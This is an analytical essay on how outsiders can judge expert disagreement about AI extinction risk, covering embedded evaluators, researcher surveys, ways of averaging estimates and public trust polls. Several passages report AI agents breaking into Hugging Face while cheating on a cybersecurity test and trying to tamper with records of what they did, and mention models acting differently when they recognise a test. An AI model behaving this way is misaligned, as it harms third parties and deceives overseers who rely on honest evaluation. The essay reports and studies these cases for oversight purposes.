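Coxon and Hubinger have seen things that their readers haven't. The companies hold the unreleased models, the training records and the reports of what went wrong, and they decide how much of this to publish. They have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But secrecy makes Goldman's tests harder to apply, because when an outside critic disagrees with a company's scientist, a novice can't tell whether the scientist has better evidence or is influenced by self-interest.

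Outsiders can help investigate AI incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, documented the incident alongside Redwood Research, another research organisation. For incidents like this, METR proposes that investigators read the transcripts, interview employees and check whether something in training encouraged the behaviour.

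Someone who knows only that a break-in happened can't tell whether it was an isolated failure or a sign of a wider problem. An outside investigation can help with that, and lets people who disagree about AI risk argue about the same facts. A sceptic may say that the agents were doing what they were trained to do, which was to get high scores, and a worried researcher may answer that they broke into another company to do it and that the next agents may pursue a worse goal. Outside documentation may not settle which interpretation is right, but it means nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word alone for what happened.

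Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Coxon described to Mills as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

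### Putting outsiders inside

Apollo's remedy is to use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging among other things to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

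Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the same company. Accenture could still do honest work, just as some company-funded drug studies reach unfavourable conclusions, but a novice has less reason to be reassured if Accenture finds nothing wrong.

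OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

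These details determine how much a clean report should lower a novice's estimate of risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. If evaluators would find and publish such a problem 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time when there is none, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, and her estimate falls to 17%. If limits on access and publication cut the 80% to 30%, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.95, and her estimate falls only to 42%. She might not be able to tell the two reports apart unless the evaluators explain what they couldn't check.

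Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo also has an interest here, since it is recommending the kind of work it does. Its staff may have chosen that work because they were already worried about AI, so financial independence from AI companies doesn't remove the effects of selection. Testing specific claims helps, because even an evaluator who expects the worst has to show readers what the models did during training.

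Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, even evaluators embedded in the company might not hear employees' concerns.

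## What should an outsider believe when the authorities disagree?

Even if every AI researcher spoke freely, a novice would hear very different estimates of the danger. Some differences disappear once she checks which question each researcher was answering, but large ones remain.

### How far apart are the experts?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert gave about 3%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, roughly an eighth as much. An outsider can easily come across only one of these figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent" and leaves out the superforecasters.

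AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the results of the group's 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

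Other respondents saw a version that asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. The higher figure makes little sense, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone doubled the median answer.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and that 2,052 replied, or 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People favour round numbers, so a modest change of opinion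 can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Nine in ten researchers did not reply, and the worried ones may have been more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would still be about 34%. The survey may also have missed some well-informed people, because companies building the most advanced systems now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

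Wording has an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Here too, different researchers answered each version. A novice who quotes only one of the dates as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out this disagreement.

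Individual researchers have given much higher numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he himself considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects further estimates, including those of Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. They are hard to compare because the conditions differ:

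| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
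| Marcus Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) |

Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of filmed interviews. The organisers found interviewees through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative. An unrepresentative sample can produce a very different average. Before the Harvard event began, its audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

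Some figures in the news aren't about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, so one very expensive cyberattack would be enough.

### Who is on each side?

Hinton, Bengio and Hubinger are among the best-known people who think the risk is serious. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes something more gradual in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*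 (2026), pointing out that people are handing AI more and more decisions, and more power with them.

LeCun is the best-known sceptic, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and change how they work. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving, because even a very capable system in a laboratory has little power over the world until people give it some, and people can decide how much to give.

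Many people fall somewhere in between. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A person can consistently believe both, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and still think it dangerous.

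### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged deeply enough with one another, so in April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 22 people. Half were domain experts worried about AI, and the other half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours reading, debating and writing forecasting questions.

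The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each median moved by a fifth of its original value, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in whether AI would help create lethal technologies or be caught seeking power. One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that one of the top cruxes would close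 only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

Even a good crux may do little to resolve a disagreement. Suppose that a worried participant would go from 20% to 24% if METR found these abilities and to 14% if it didn't, while a sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.6% or 0.07%. A positive finding would change the sceptic's mind substantially, making their estimate five times as high. But the gap between the two would grow from about 20 percentage points to more than 23, because the worried participant's estimate would rise by more points.

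The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the evidence the sceptics had asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into the company and tried to tamper with records of what they had done, Chan and colleagues write. The incident still doesn't resolve the crux about METR, because that required an AI system to copy itself and resist being shut down. A sceptic should probably be more worried than before, but need not put the risk anywhere near 20%.

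### Why do they still disagree?

The sceptics may not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. But people who aren't worried about AI have less reason to read about its dangers, so the lack of worry may have come first. The eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could explain the other side's arguments well and still weren't persuaded. The group is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that more reading wouldn't bring the two sides together.

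The two groups disagreed about timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But they gave similar chances that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, but they mostly thought that anything terrible would take much longer, and that killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable system.

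The sceptics and the worried also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Many sceptics thought extinction by 2100 was an extraordinary claim that depended on a long chain of speculation, while many of the worried thought it was extraordinary to assume that people could build something more intelligent than themselves and stay in charge of it. A novice can't learn which starting point is better from any forecasting question that resolves by 2030.

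Some disagreement is merely about words. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists, while 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. They can't all mean the same thing by "AGI". Clearer definitions would help, but they wouldn't give the experts a record of predicting AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts necessarily lack one.

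### Choosing, averaging or refusing to choose

An outsider could side with one camp, average the two, suspend judgement or keep the whole range of views.

Siding with one camp is the simplest response, and it lets her learn that camp's reasons and follow them as they change. But she would need to be extremely sure of her choice. Suppose she is 95% sure that the sceptics are the better judges and 5% sure that the worried experts are. If she would adopt each camp's estimate on learning that it was the better judge, her own estimate should be 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. That is about nine times the sceptics' estimate. If she were 95% sure of the worried experts instead, her estimate would be about 19%, close to theirs.

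If she has no idea which camp to trust, she could give each an equal weight. There are two common ways to do this, and they give very different answers. The arithmetic mean averages the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds converts them into odds, which here are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and takes the square root of their product:

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.0012}{2} \approx 0.10 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0012} \approx 0.017$$

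The first result is a probability of about 10%. The second is in odds, which convert to a probability of 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean is right if the outsider thinks one camp is the better judge but doesn't know which, because it is the calculation in the last example with weights of 50% each. Its weakness is that it would barely change if the sceptics became far more confident and lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.00012%.

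With the geometric mean of odds, the same change would cut the answer from 1.7% to about 0.05%. The 1.7% answer treats the two camps evenly in the sense that its odds are about 14 times lower than the worried experts' and 14 times higher than the sceptics'. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people average before or after learning something new. If both camps saw evidence that was four times as probable with a catastrophe coming as without one, the geometric mean would be 6.5% in either order, while the arithmetic mean would be 31% if the outsider averaged first and 25% if she averaged afterwards. (The difference goes away if she also uses the evidence to adjust how much she trusts each camp, as she should.) But one person who says the risk is exactly zero would make the whole group's geometric mean zero.

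For someone who can't tell which camp to trust, the arithmetic mean makes more sense. But it matters even more whose estimates she averages:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration: 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 2022 tournament: 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The institute chose the people in the first row because they disagreed strongly. The experts in the tournament had a median of 3%, so an outsider who takes 20% as the experts' view has given the most worried experts extra weight before doing any averaging. The two figures also cover slightly different events, since the 20% includes a permanent collapse.

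Hardwig thought that a layperson who can't rank the experts should suspend belief. This is reasonable for the exact probability of such a catastrophe. But she can still believe that humanity will probably get through the century without one, because both groups in the collaboration thought so, even though a few people such as Williams would disagree.

Keeping a range, such as 0.12% to 20%, is more informative than suspending judgement and more honest than choosing a single number. Its limits are somewhat arbitrary, since adding Williams and LeCun would widen it to between roughly zero and 70%. She also can't use the range alone to decide on a policy that is justified at one end but not at the other. But she can use it to see which decisions depend on the dispute.

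### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from their understanding of how asteroids move. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their probabilities as little more than feelings expressed in numbers. They add that a government shouldn't restrict its citizens' freedom on the basis of a stranger's hunch, because it needs reasons those citizens can examine.

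Nobody can properly test these estimates. If humanity survives until 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03 (0.9962 / 0.97). A novice who began undecided between them would by then be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. If a safeguard would halve the risk of extinction but cause harm one thousandth as bad as extinction, someone who weighs expected harms against expected benefits should adopt it when the risk is above 0.2%. A government that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no one in it has named a figure. The safeguard would be worth adopting on the superforecasters' median estimate but not on the sceptics' 0.12%.

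This reply shows that governments can't avoid taking a position, but not that they need a precise one. Refusing the safeguard implies at most that officials think the risk is below 0.2%, and they might have refused for other reasons, such as doubts about whether it would work. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept the reply and still prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their argument is most persuasive against someone who multiplies a guess of 10% by billions of lives and presents the result as a measurement.

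### How cautious to be

An outsider's belief about the risk is separate from her view of how cautiously society should act. Most people who insure their homes against fire don't expect a fire. If the sceptics' 0.12% were the chance that everyone alive would die, the expected loss would be nearly ten million lives, so even someone who shares their view could want a good deal of caution. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could still oppose a particular law if she thought it wouldn't reduce the risk.

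The AI Impacts survey provides some evidence that people separate support for safety research from views on the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they were much more divided about the speed of development over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. So an outsider who keeps a wide range of estimates for the risk of extinction can support more safety research without first deciding who is right, because researchers with very different estimates support it too.

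Slowing AI down is a harder choice. The argument for it is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. But a delay also harms people if better AI would have produced a cure for their disease in time, and it gives somebody the power to decide who must wait. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to consider limits on the pace of progress, warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. How much a society should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster is partly a question of values, on which AI experts have no special authority.

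### What rivals can write together

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its contributors, about a hundred in all, include Hinton, who fears extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such fears are speculative. The report mostly sets out the evidence on each risk and where experts differ. It doesn't give its own probability of extinction or recommend particular policies. It concludes that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

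This makes the report a good place for a novice to look for common ground, though contributors don't necessarily agree with every sentence. The drawback of its caution is that a text acceptable to people with such different views will tend to leave out whatever they would argue about most. It also appeared five months before the Hugging Face incident.

The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others, is different because it argues for a conclusion. They agreed that the possibility deserves urgent attention, but they gave no probability for an intelligence explosion or for extinction, so readers can't tell whether Hinton and Pachocki would have named similar figures. They discuss disagreement mainly by listing what might prevent an explosion or make it less harmful. For example, AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before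 it does in everything else, which would give society more time to respond.

The authorities are most useful to an outsider when they say what evidence would count against them. AI researchers test new ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are enough, it might. Chan and colleagues say they don't know which is true, and they want governments to consider making AI companies report the figures that would help settle the question.

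## Whom does the public trust on AI, and how well is that trust placed?

Few people will read the paper by Chan and colleagues. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, the top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The public's beliefs about AI therefore depend on which of these sources people trust and whether those sources are trustworthy.

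Trust calibration is the degree to which a person gives trust to reliable sources and withholds it from unreliable ones. Suppose that half of all sources on AI are reliable, and compare three people:

| Person | Reliable sources she trusts | Unreliable sources she trusts | All sources she trusts | Share of her trusted sources that are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 85% | 53% |
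| Cynical | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 53% |
| Discriminating | 70% | 20% | 45% | 78% |

The trusting person does barely better than she would by picking sources at random. The cynic is half as likely as the trusting person to trust any source, good or bad, so she trusts fewer sources, and they are no more reliable. A pollster who asked only how many sources people trust could hardly distinguish the cynic from the discriminating person.

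The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If r is the share of sources that are reliable, h the chance that a person trusts a reliable source and f the chance that she trusts an unreliable one, then:

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{trusted}) = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Only the ratio h / f matters about the person, and it is 1.125 for the first two people and 3.5 for the third. Trusting more can even lower the share of trusted sources that are reliable. If the third person became ten percentage points more likely to trust every source, her share would fall from 78% to 73%. If only a fifth of all sources were reliable, then at her current rates of trust, fewer than half of the sources she trusted would be reliable.

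### Whom people say they trust

Nobody can directly measure how well the public's trust in sources on AI is placed, because there is no agreed list of reliable sources. Polls measure only how much people trust each kind of source, and the answers depend on what people are trusting the source to do.

The public usually trusts scientists most on AI. In the survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, people most often trusted university AI researchers for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. About 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read in its questionnaire that many researchers think superhuman AI could arrive within months of expert-level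 AI, which may have influenced some answers.

The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, though the results were not favorable to AI companies.

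Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national panel to rate scientists from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence was less than half as large (3.65 compared with 3.91), so people doubted AI scientists' character more than their ability. Some respondents may have pictured a professor and others an OpenAI employee, so part of the lower score may reflect sensible caution about company scientists.

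Companies do better in polls when government is the alternative. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the technology industry to oversee AI, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The reported answers did not include scientists. The campaign group Demand Progress published a poll the same month in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). A voter could give both answers if she distrusts companies but distrusts politicians more.

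Morning Consult found a similar pattern in its *AI Trust Report 2026* when it asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The share of people who said yes minus the share who said no was −14 points for AI companies, −22 for news organisations and −28 for the federal government. Only friends, family and the respondents themselves had positive scores.

How much people trust journalists also depends on how the question is worded. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) polled 1,036 adults in summer 2026 about information in general. It found that 49% were very or extremely likely to believe something if scientists had verified it, but only 17% were if the media had verified it. People probably take "the media" to mean a different group from the "independent technology journalists" who did fairly well in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

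Only the questions about guidance and information concern deference in the sense of adopting someone's beliefs. A person might think an Anthropic engineer knows more than anyone about the dangers of a new model and still not trust Anthropic to decide whether to release it.

These results are also American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

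### Do they trust the right people?

The public's preference for independent scientists over chief executives fits Goldman's advice to consider what experts have to gain. The public also has good reason to be wary of companies that reveal little about themselves. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% of adults said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI.

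But people can't decide what to believe about extinction risk just by trusting university researchers as a group. Bengio and Narayanan have both made their careers at universities, and they disagree about it. Someone who trusts both still has to choose between them using the tests that novices find hard to apply.

People who trust nobody avoid being misled, but they miss a lot of good information. On questions like those in the 2022 forecasting tournament, almost any expert or superforecaster would have been a better guide than the public's own guesses.

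The Future of Life Institute also tested people on what AI can already do. Those who got at most 7 of the 16 answers right trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Those who got at least 12 right favoured university researchers, though 26% of them trusted nobody. In the Washington AI Network's poll, people who use AI daily preferred an AI company's chief executive to their member of Congress on how to regulate AI, by 44% to 34%, whereas the public as a whole preferred Congress.

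CARMA, a media analysis company, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in coverage of AI, although they were among the least trusted sources on the subject. Academics were the most trusted.

### A gap between experts and the public

If the public trusts AI experts most, one might expect the two groups to have similar views. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison that found large differences. It asked both groups how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life, and Pew Research Center gives these results:

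| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center built its list of experts from people who had spoken at or published in 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It emailed 7,933 of them in the United States and received 1,013 usable responses, about 13%. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading meeting for machine-learning research, to the AI in Finance Summit New York, and Pew deliberately included people who study AI's business uses, social effects and ethics. The 5,410 members of the public came from a panel that Pew recruits at random and weights to match the population. Pew couldn't weight the experts in the same way because nobody knows the makeup of the full population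 of AI experts.

The choice of experts affects the result. Among those who replied, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned, which, given the overall figure, implies that about three-quarters of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 42%. The difference from the public would still be very large, but people who give talks at AI conferences are also likely to view AI favorably.

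The gap doesn't show which group is mistaken, because excitement is not a prediction. Both groups may also be right about their own lives. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and it is quite possible that AI will enrich the people who build it while other people will lose their jobs. Job losses concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. The groups almost agreed about inaccurate information from AI, with 70% of experts and 66% of the public highly concerned.

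Pew asked about daily life, so the answers are weak evidence of what respondents think about extinction. A novice who defers to experts on whether a model can do a task has no similar reason to feel the way they do about AI.

### Do expert warnings change people's minds?

There is little experimental evidence on this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among 89 people in the Harvard audience at a March 2026 book talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. They had chosen to attend, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the change would last a week. Their median was already well above the 10% median of AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey and ended further from it, so if those researchers are the authority, the event made the audience less accurate.

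An earlier study of American and Dutch adults, described in *Paper Summary*, asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, before and after they saw material about the risk. The researchers counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect. This is a poor measure because it can count chance variation as an effect. Suppose the material did nothing, but 30% of people happened to give a slightly higher number the second time and 30% a slightly lower one. The researchers would conclude that the material had worked on 30% of people.

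*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would most likely mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. But people can believe a warning without acting on it, particularly if they can't see what they could do.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why some members of the public rejected it, and suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash. Some people may have thought the other threats were more serious, but they could still have been quite worried about AI.

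None of these studies tested how people respond to being told how many experts agree, or to seeing experts argue. Psychologists have tested consensus messages much more often on climate change. In a typical experiment, they tell people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People usually raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, and their own beliefs about the climate also change, but by less.

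Such a message would be hard to write for AI. The closest equivalent may be that 78% of the 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. As with the 2023 statement, their agreement shows little about how large they think the risk is. Climate scientists also agree about something they have measured for decades, while AI experts would be forecasting an unprecedented event.

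The public rated climate scientists 3.62 for trustworthiness in 2023 and AI scientists 2.97 in 2025, according to Walter and colleagues, so people may give less weight to what AI scientists say. But political ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings for climate scientists and only 2% of the variation for AI scientists, so fewer people may have a political reason to reject what AI scientists tell them.

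Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. They found that 48% of people with high regard for science considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those with low regard. If people were already deferring to scientists' warnings about AI, those with high regard for science should have been more worried. Perhaps many people hadn't heard the warnings, or had heard scientists on both sides.

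A good experiment would tell people the range of expert estimates of AI risk and check whether their own estimates moved towards it. Someone who starts at 70% should usually become less worried after hearing that the median researcher says 10%, while someone who starts at 0.1% should become more worried. A test that counts only increases in worry as success would score the first response as a failure.

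### The parties change places

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows how this reversed:

| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

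The national figure was the same in 2023 and 2026 because the two parties had each moved ten points in opposite directions. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly moved. If people had been responding only to news about what AI could do, the parties should have moved in the same direction. Many may have taken their cue from politicians they like. A more charitable explanation is that they were responding to the Republican administration that took over in 2025, since how worried one should be about AI depends partly on who is governing it.

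By October 2026, the partisan division extended to the risk of extinction. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The poll didn't define "high", so a person who considers a 10% chance of extinction high could have the same estimate as the median researcher.

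Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans also said that AI was developing too fast.

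Neither party has won much trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026, 20% said Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% said Democrats were, and 33% said neither was doing a good job, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

It is less clear whether the division has changed which experts people trust. Walter and colleagues found that the gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists shrank from 0.48 points in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that partisans rated AI as almost equally risky but differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys came before the reversal that Pew recorded in June 2026. If views of AI scientists now follow party lines too, whether a warning from Hinton persuades people may depend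 mainly on how they vote.

### How a survey figure reached the public

Even people who trust the right experts may hear a distorted version of those experts' views. In November 2026, TVW, a Washington State public affairs channel, broadcast an interview with Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher cited the AI Impacts survey and said that the median researcher saw roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if "we keep building it".

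The number is right, and Scher made clear that it was approximate. But the survey asked about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects AI to take power from people without killing them could put extinction at 2% and still answer 10%. Since the question combined the two outcomes, we can't tell from the answers what probability the median researcher gives to AI that "kills us all".

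Scher's "if we keep building it" was not in the question either, and it changes the meaning in the other direction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people will stop building more powerful AI in time, which would remove the danger. If her overall estimate is 10%, her estimate if we keep building it should be 12.5%.

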